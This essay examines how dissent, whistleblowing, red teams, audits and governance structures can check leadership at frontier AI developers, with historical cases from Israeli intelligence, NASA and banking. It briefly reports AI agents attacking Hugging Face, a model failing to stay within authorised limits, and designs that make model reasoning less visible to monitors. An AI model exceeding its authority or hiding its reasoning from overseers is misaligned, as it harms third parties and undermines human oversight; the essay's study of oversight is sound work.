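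Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four options in a hiring case. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best option only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best option. Groups that started with disagreement chose it more often, even when nobody had initially preferred it.

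An appointed critic might be most useful where real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure gave the person in the minority a chance to be heard, though one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

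### Why a role is easy to discount

An objection is stronger evidence of a problem when the speaker takes a risk by making it. Suppose one planned release in ten has a serious hidden defect. A devil's advocate objects to every release, so her objection leaves the chance of a defect at 10%. An engineer who risks annoying his boss whenever he speaks up might object to 60% of the defective releases and 5% of the sound ones. When he objects, the chance of a defect rises to 57% (0.06 divided by 0.06 + 0.045).

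The devil's advocate may still have excellent arguments, but listeners have to work through them to learn anything. An executive who lacks the time or expertise to do that has no other reason to slow down, whereas the engineer's objection gives her one even before she understands it.

This can't be the full explanation, since Nemeth's participants ignored an advocate even when they knew that she believed what she was arguing. Her belief may have carried less weight because she took no risk by speaking when asked. Nemeth also points out that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part to change his position. Arguing with him is therefore a bit pointless, so the rest of the group don't have to examine their own side in order to win.

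The role can also be hard on the critic. Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt that their own sense of belonging was under threat. An employee assigned the role for a month might well soften her criticism to avoid that feeling.

### What a laboratory can say about executives

Some of these experiments used students, so their results may not apply to executives, but others used working people. The 201 participants in the German study had jobs in companies and public bodies. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the methods using fast-rising middle managers as participants.

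The experiment's setting limits how well it applies to AI developers more than its choice of participants does. Nemeth's participants had no money at stake in the injury claim, had no history with the dissenter, and couldn't fire her. An executive at an AI developer may have spent two years on the model that a critic wants to delay, and may also decide whether that critic is promoted. Because the experimenters kept the arguments identical, they can show that the label "devil's advocate" made the difference for their participants, but not how large the difference would be with billions of dollars at stake, or whether it would persist under a boss who punishes people for disagreeing.

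Research on real top management teams suggests that disagreement has costs there too. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) reports, from two samples, that conflict had contradictory effects on how good decisions were and how willingly the team accepted them. A short experiment also can't show what happens to an official critic after many objections, so it helps to look at an organisation that has employed such critics for half a century.

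### Israel's official sceptics

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had rated an offensive as improbable up to that day. In 1974, on the recommendation of an inquiry held after the attack, military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true". American intelligence agencies also tried a devil's advocacy programme after the war. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls that programme largely unknown.

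The Israeli unit has been right about important things, but its warnings have not always been acted on. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off the coast and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued that it did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

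The same thing seems to have happened before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that the head of the unit gave four warnings. He sent papers to all senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet, but he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

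Much of this comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, when any officer would have wanted to have been right. As he recalled it, his argument was also about a confrontation in general, not a mass invasion. A unit whose job is to contradict will sometimes be right by luck, so judging it fairly would require counting its false alarms. Still, he gave precise dates and said that the papers went to many people, so the story would be easy to refute if it were false.

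By then the unit had little influence. In *7 October*, Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes that it had lost officers, that its commander held a lower rank than before and that it was no longer relevant. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that the unit had a handful of staff and that senior officials ignored both papers.

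They also ignored people whose job was not to contradict them, so his role alone may not explain why they ignored him. According to Lawfare, a young non-commissioned officer wrote three warnings over six months in 2023 about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. IDA reports that when a sergeant known as "V" insisted that the attack was no longer just a plan on paper, a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary" to him. Bar, who seems to be describing the same woman, says that she had translated Hamas's captured plan and kept asking for a meeting about it. On 28 September her superiors agreed to hold one after the holidays, but Hamas attacked before it took place. The Cipher Brief reports that an officer threatened a soldier watching the border with a court martial if she kept talking about an attack.

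These women believed what they said and took risks to say it, so theirs was the kind of dissent that the experiments support. Even the heads of military intelligence had trouble getting a hearing. Bar writes that in the spring of 2023 they asked to brief the security cabinet on a new warning of war, and political leaders blocked them. CTC Sentinel (2024) likewise attributes the failure to accumulated problems at both the political and intelligence levels. Appointed and real dissent both failed, so the episode can't show that appointed dissent is worse, but it does show that neither is worth much when the people who receive a warning are free not to act on it.

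### Red teams

A red team plays the enemy. The name comes from the Cold War, when "red" meant the Soviet side, according to *פרקליט השטן* in the Israeli military journal Maarachot. A devil's advocate might say that a base is poorly guarded, while a red team tries to break into it. Many AI developers also use the term for people who test a model before its release by trying to make it misbehave.

Nemeth doubts that red teaming solves the problem of authenticity, because red team members are still playing a role. This seems right when two teams only debate. But if a red team demonstrates that a model can write working attack code, the code works whether or not the team cares about cybersecurity. A critic who can produce such evidence depends much less on her colleagues believing she is sincere.

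Leaders can still change the rules of the exercise. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy forces and used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of troops were waiting to train for the rest of the exercise. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The restrictions meant that the later American successes were weak evidence that the plan would work. An AI company can weaken a test in the same way by forbidding its red team to use the most promising attacks, so the team should be able to report which methods it was not allowed to try.

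### How to design the job

A company can rotate the role of critic or make it permanent. Rotation spreads the unpopularity, but a critic who returns to the product team next month has a reason to avoid upsetting her colleagues there, and she won't have time to learn much. A permanent critic can build a record. If she has objected to four of the last 20 releases and three of those went badly, executives have a good reason to listen to her fifth objection. This only works if she is allowed to agree, because the objections of a critic who must oppose everything don't help executives tell bad releases from good ones. A permanent post also needs protection from a slow decline like the Israeli unit's. For instance, the board could require managers to get its consent before cutting the critic's staff or rank.

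A company can do better by looking for disagreement that already exists. Before a release meeting, each committee member could privately write down whether they would release the model and what worries them most. Anyone opposed would then get time to speak and help preparing their case. This matches the experiments more closely than assigning the role to someone who has no doubts, and it takes perhaps half an hour. Formal channels for staff objections can bring in people who aren't on the committee. The Cipher Brief similarly proposes that intelligence agencies train all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few official contrarians.

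The critic also needs raw evidence. By his own account, the head of the Israeli unit argued mainly from regional diplomacy, while junior staff had the captured plan and the reports of exercises. Bar writes that soldiers' reports about these exercises never reached the central analysts, and that the right people never retrieved the plan from a shared pool of intelligence. The unit had access to every senior decision-maker, and with that material it might have made a much stronger case to them. In an AI company, a critic who sees only a summary slide can question its reasoning but can't discover that someone left out the worst test result. She needs the test transcripts and logs, and permission to question the engineers who ran the tests.

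Finally, leaders can accept a duty to answer in writing. The chief executive would have to state which of the critic's claims she rejects, on what evidence, and what would change her mind. She would keep the final decision but could no longer ignore an objection. The answer has to be due before the release, or it will come too late, as the sergeant's meeting did. It should also go to the board, because otherwise only the chief executive could judge whether it is any good. None of the experiments above tested such a duty, and the answers could easily become boilerplate. A board could guard against this by picking a few answers each year and asking the critic whether they addressed her objections.

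## How can an AI developer's staff object, and what has happened to those who did?

Employees who object to a plan can complain about it or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives them more reason to try to change things from inside.

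Hirschman saw that the chance to leave makes people less willing to complain but makes their complaints more effective. Suppose a researcher wants a two-week delay that would cost the company $10 million, and losing him would cost it $15 million. If the chief executive believes he will resign unless she agrees, delaying costs the company less. But she may doubt that he would resign if it would cost him $2 million in shares. Similarly, she is more likely to act on a complaint when she knows that staff could take it to the board or a regulator next.

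An organisation may not mind losing its critics this way. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who minded most switched to lorries, and public money covered the lost revenue. An AI developer with eager investors could lose its most worried researchers just as easily. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, after both of the team's leaders left, according to The Next Web. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two more safety-related teams had gone by February 2026.

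Staff who object but stay can lose their influence. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Lyndon Johnson's government, hoping to do more good from inside. Johnson used to greet one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The officials were sincere, but their colleagues came to discount them much as they would a devil's advocate, because their objections were predictable and nobody expected them to resign.

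### Three channels in the American government

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats were unhappy about Vietnam. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy writes a message explaining why and proposing an alternative. The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, so the diplomat's ambassador can't block it. They circulate it to the Secretary and other senior officials. Under the department's manual, the planners should acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The manual forbids retaliation.

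Staff sent about 120 messages in the first four decades. Some of the best-known ones changed little. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama didn't order them. About 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, and his press secretary said they could "either get with the program or they can go". On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell on 15 August, before the last troops had gone. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied. The channel gets a warning to top officials within days, which the Israeli sergeant didn't manage to do in 2023, but those officials don't have to act on it.

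The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, adds an independent review. An employee who can't settle a technical disagreement with a supervisor files a "differing professional opinion", which explains the objection and its consequences for safety. A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people who had no part in the disputed decision, including one from names the employee suggests. The panel interviews people and writes a report. The manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff.

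Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, his appeal failed in 2014, and the plant kept running. But the agency released the file, so any seismologist can read his argument and the reply to it. Publishing the reply is better than answering privately because managers who know that experts will read their reasons have to give decent ones.

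NASA's channel goes further and gives engineers part of the decision. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam hit its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage during the flight, but managers refused, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it safe. They recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

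In the system NASA built, the chief engineer holds this authority and delegates it to engineers throughout the agency. A project manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs these engineers' agreement. If the engineers refuse, both sides write down the facts and their reasons and take the dispute up a level, if necessary to NASA's administrator. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to endorse a launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway. The two objectors accepted his decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery came home safely. The safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, because a launch with a one in 50 risk of disaster would still end well 98% of the time.

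Griffin kept the final say, but he had to openly overrule two named officials whose budgets didn't depend on the launch. An AI developer could copy this without giving anyone a veto over its chief executive. It would need safety engineers whose pay and promotion the product team doesn't control, and a rule that the product team can't waive a test without those engineers' agreement.

### What AI developers have let their staff say

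Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were satisfied or had been silenced. The law hadn't ended these terms, but after the press reported them, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former staff from the promise.

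In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If no such process existed or it failed, they wanted staff to be free to go public, provided they protected trade secrets. They argued that existing law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, while much of what worried them was legal.

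Companies have since written down more of their rules. In late 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and acknowledges that staff may go to government agencies. In its safety framework of the same year, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which offers a helpline and forbids retaliation. Most of these channels handle complaints about broken rules. An engineer who thinks the company is heading for disaster while following its rules needs something closer to the nuclear regulator's panel, which considers whether a decision is right even when the rules allow it.

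Raising concerns with executives informally has not always been enough. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. The warning reached people with the power to act on it, but they put the schedule first. Under a rule like NASA's, the executives would have had to get the agreement of an engineer with no stake in the schedule or overrule that engineer in writing.

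After the attack, employees of several companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined the term "pacing", put the number of signatures at 1,386. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. A company would find it much harder to replace a tenth of its staff than one unhappy researcher, and a rival whose own staff had signed the same letter would be a less attractive place to move to.

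Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing ahead irresponsibly. His warning drew a broader political response than earlier ones from AI companies' staff, including from Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing.

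Hirschman's theory helps explain why Coxon resigned so publicly. A customer who dislikes a railway can stop using it, but a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone faces the same danger after he resigns, so leaving quietly would have gained Coxon little. The effect of his resignation alone is hard to judge because it came after the employees' letter and days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon said had shocked him.

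### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers or breaches of the act, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. The act does not protect a salesperson who overhears that a test went badly, for example. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group covered. Covered staff may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter.

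The danger must also meet a high threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer might expect a model to escape its test environment and break into another company's servers, causing no deaths and perhaps $20 million in repair costs. Her concern would probably fall short of the threshold, even if the same weakness could do far more harm next year. She might still be protected if her company had violated the act, for instance by making false statements about its safety practices, or had broken another law. If the company's plan was reckless but legal, she would have little protection.

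The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker can go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. But it too protects only people who report breaches of law, so it does not protect someone who reports a lawful experiment because they think it is too dangerous to run.

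The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Grassley also tried in late September to get the bill through the Senate without a full debate. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would give people six years to bring a claim but, unlike the American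 programme for reporting securities fraud, would pay them no reward.

Even the federal bill would mainly protect employees who report to officials, Congress or their own employer. None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who tells a private evaluator such as METR about a legal but dangerous plan. As long as governments leave much of the testing to private organisations, employees will be least protected when they talk to the people who do most of the checking.

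Retaliation is also hard to prove. Under SB 53, an employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her, but a company nearly always has another reason to offer. Early in 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably can't either.

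### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluator. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that all three had publicly criticised the pace or the risks of AI in September. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

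Their dispute with OpenAI grew out of a technical question about how models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In a 2025 paper they led, Balesni and Korbak had argued that developers should preserve researchers' ability to do this. By summer 2026 people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models think longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says that he discussed the OpenAI proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had the company's permission to share a version without company secrets with Greenblatt. This account and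 the details of the inquiry below come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for this work. He says he complained internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak spoke to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

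On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

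The researchers say they received no written explanation. Korbak says he was told, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reprinted a post in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the stated reason "pretextual".

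Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, shared it with nobody and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not say what was.

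OpenAI says all three broke clear policies more than once and mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the statement in full. The research leaders said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that the company never fires people for that. The spokeswoman said nobody had approved using Signal for this work, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny being its source.

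Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that some of the conversations took place on Signal. They disagree about the real reason for the dismissals, whether any secret left the company, whether the three knew they were breaking a rule, and whether OpenAI would have done the same to people it found less troublesome. In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it, so nobody outside the company can test its account. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have good legal reasons to do so.

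Both accounts may also be partly true. Korbak could have broken a messaging rule while doing the job OpenAI gave him, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule strictly because he was a nuisance. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who used disappearing messages for work. If it fired only the safety researchers and reprimanded the others, its explanation would look weak. The researchers' explanation would look weak if OpenAI had also fired several employees outside safety research for the same thing.

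OpenAI's record helps only a little in judging the new dismissals. In April 2024 it fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz thinks the company's history justified scepticism about the new dismissals, and a run of similar disputes does make a pretext more likely. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break confidentiality rules, and one would expect them to be fired for it more often.

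The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep models' reasoning readable and to let its safety researchers continue talking openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so in any case.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Korbak was still disappointed by the assessors' limited access, and on X he called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise", Boise State Public Radio reported. On 29 October the 20 Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They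 wanted answers by 13 November.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is true. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. He is not a neutral witness, but their fear would make sense. For example, an engineer who would lose $1 million in unvested shares if OpenAI fired her might want to call an evaluator about a worrying test. She would risk nothing if she knew that the rules allowed the call, but if she thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will later decide it broke a rule, her expected loss is $50,000, and she gains nothing personally by calling. A vague rule would therefore deter her more than a strict one that she understands.

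### A rule for both secrets and candour

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess". A short list of forbidden subjects, which staff could check before talking to an outside group, would be a good start. Anthropic took this approach when it gave METR's staff access in October. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in categories where the company considers the risk of a leak high, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models).

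The information a company keeps secret can be the same information that worries its staff. Balesni was worried about the designs themselves, so under Anthropic's list he couldn't have fully explained his worry to METR. A company could let staff describe a design's effect without revealing the method. For example, they could tell an evaluator that the next model writes down a tenth as much of its reasoning. The evaluator would then know what to ask about but not how to build the model. A rival who heard this would still learn something, so the company would give up a little secrecy. The company could also show the full design to one or two reviewers, who would read it in its offices and never take a copy.

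American trade-secret law already has an exception of this kind. Since 2016, people have not been liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend the exception to reports of substantial dangers that break no law. Companies would have less to fear from such reports than from leaks to the press, because the official would also have to keep the secret.

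Staff also need a way to talk that the company can trust and managers can't casually read. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but they also destroyed a record that might have cleared him. A company could provide its own channel for talking to evaluators and have an outside law firm keep the messages and open them only to investigate a specific leak. In return, staff would have to stay off private apps for this work. Security officers would then have much less reason to ask for anyone's phone.

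Finally, a company could change how it dismisses people who have recently raised a safety concern. If it suspected one of them of leaking, it could cut off their access to files the same day to prevent further damage, and keep paying them while a small panel reviewed the evidence. The employee would suggest one of the panel's members, as at the nuclear regulator. The company would have to tell the employee in writing what it believed they had leaked and which rule that broke. The panel would report to the board, and leadership could still fire the employee afterwards. Some employees who expected to be fired for poor work would no doubt raise a concern just to get the review, but each case would cost the company only a few weeks' salary.

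## Can a developer's own risk officers, board or trust stop its leadership?

An employee's objection usually needs someone more powerful to act on it. Inside the company, this could be a risk officer, an internal auditor or the board. Many banks organise these roles using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business, who answer for the risks they take. The second line, risk and compliance staff, sets limits and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, tests whether everyone else's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it tests.

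Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the three-lines model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In the earlier example of a Friday release, the builders would run the cybersecurity tests and fix what they found. Risk staff would decide which tests the AI model had to pass and ask about odd results. The auditors might arrive a month later, pick five recent releases and check whether all the required tests took place, whether the failures appeared in the summary that executives saw, and whether anyone lowered the pass mark just before a deadline. Auditors tell the board how far it can trust the people who judge whether a model is dangerous, and don't usually make that judgment themselves.

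Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk. A model can gain a dangerous ability without anyone expecting or noticing it, and once the public has the model, harm is hard to prevent. The board hears about these problems mainly from managers, who may be eager to release. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's theory, if auditors raised the board's chance of understanding a matter from 20% to 50%, the board would approve management's proposals on trust in 45% of cases (0.5 × 0.9) instead of 72%. Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers, giving them a route to the board that their managers don't control.

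Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last problem seems especially hard in AI. An accountant can confirm that a test took place, but judging whether it measures the danger takes a researcher, and the best-qualified one may have helped design the test.

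*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the practical choices, including who should do the audits and how often. Auditors employed by the company will probably keep its secrets, but their careers will depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, but using one adds a risk of leaks. An annual audit could miss several models, while a monthly one would take up a lot of engineers' time.

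Banks' experience with risk officers has been mixed. Paul Moore, who ran the regulatory risk department at the British bank HBOS, says he warned directors that the bank was selling too aggressively and growing too fast. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004 and gave the job to a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. The accounting firm KPMG rejected Moore's claims after an inquiry for the bank, but in 2008 HBOS nearly collapsed and had to be rescued. A parliamentary commission on banking standards wrote in 2013 that the three lines model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

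Risk officers' status does seem to matter. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rates large American banks on the power of their risk staff, using signs such as whether the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives. Banks that rated higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Cautious banks probably give their risk officers more power, so the caution may explain some of the difference. But Ellul and Yerramilli also found, in 16 years of data, that a higher rating in one year went with lower risk in the next, other things equal. If a developer pays its head of risk far less than its head of product, its risk staff will probably lose most arguments.

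### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or his designee then decides whether to release the model and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's latest rewrite of its rules may change some of this.

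Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before releasing the model, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder would be much harder for a chief executive to push aside than Moore was for Crosby. But each co-founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a founder in this post has a huge financial interest in the products he may have to hold back.

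Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves these decisions to "appropriate" governance bodies inside Google, and earlier versions named a few internal councils as examples. An outsider can't tell from this who decides or who could overrule them. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above these councils. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

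The advisers at all three companies work for the people they advise, and the companies can change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it promises to confirm first that the risk has changed and to say publicly that it is relaxing them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote a policy that had committed it to pausing development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The new version relies on publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous the company's models are. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

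Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would get ahead and nobody would be safer. This could well be true, but it also means that the commitment applies only when waiting would do the company little harm, as when it has a long lead rather than a close race. Outsiders now get more information about Anthropic's risks and a weaker promise about what it will do in response. The 2024 policy required the board's approval for changes, after consultation with the trust, so both had a chance to defend the old pledge. They may have agreed with the argument for dropping it. Either way, the episode shows that a framework does little to constrain a company whose leaders and board want to change it.

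### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's internal tests have sometimes changed its actions. In August 2026, after testing GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that it couldn't rule out the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In September it began releasing the model but planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) calls the framework behind this compromise an internal policy, and it left the decision to leadership. OpenAI also introduced a "blocking" evaluation of Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. Staff could not start using the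 model until this evaluation was complete.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but never did. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. An agent with this fault might be allowed to test one company's server and then break into another's because that helped with the task. The Hugging Face attack in July had already shown how much damage such behaviour could do.

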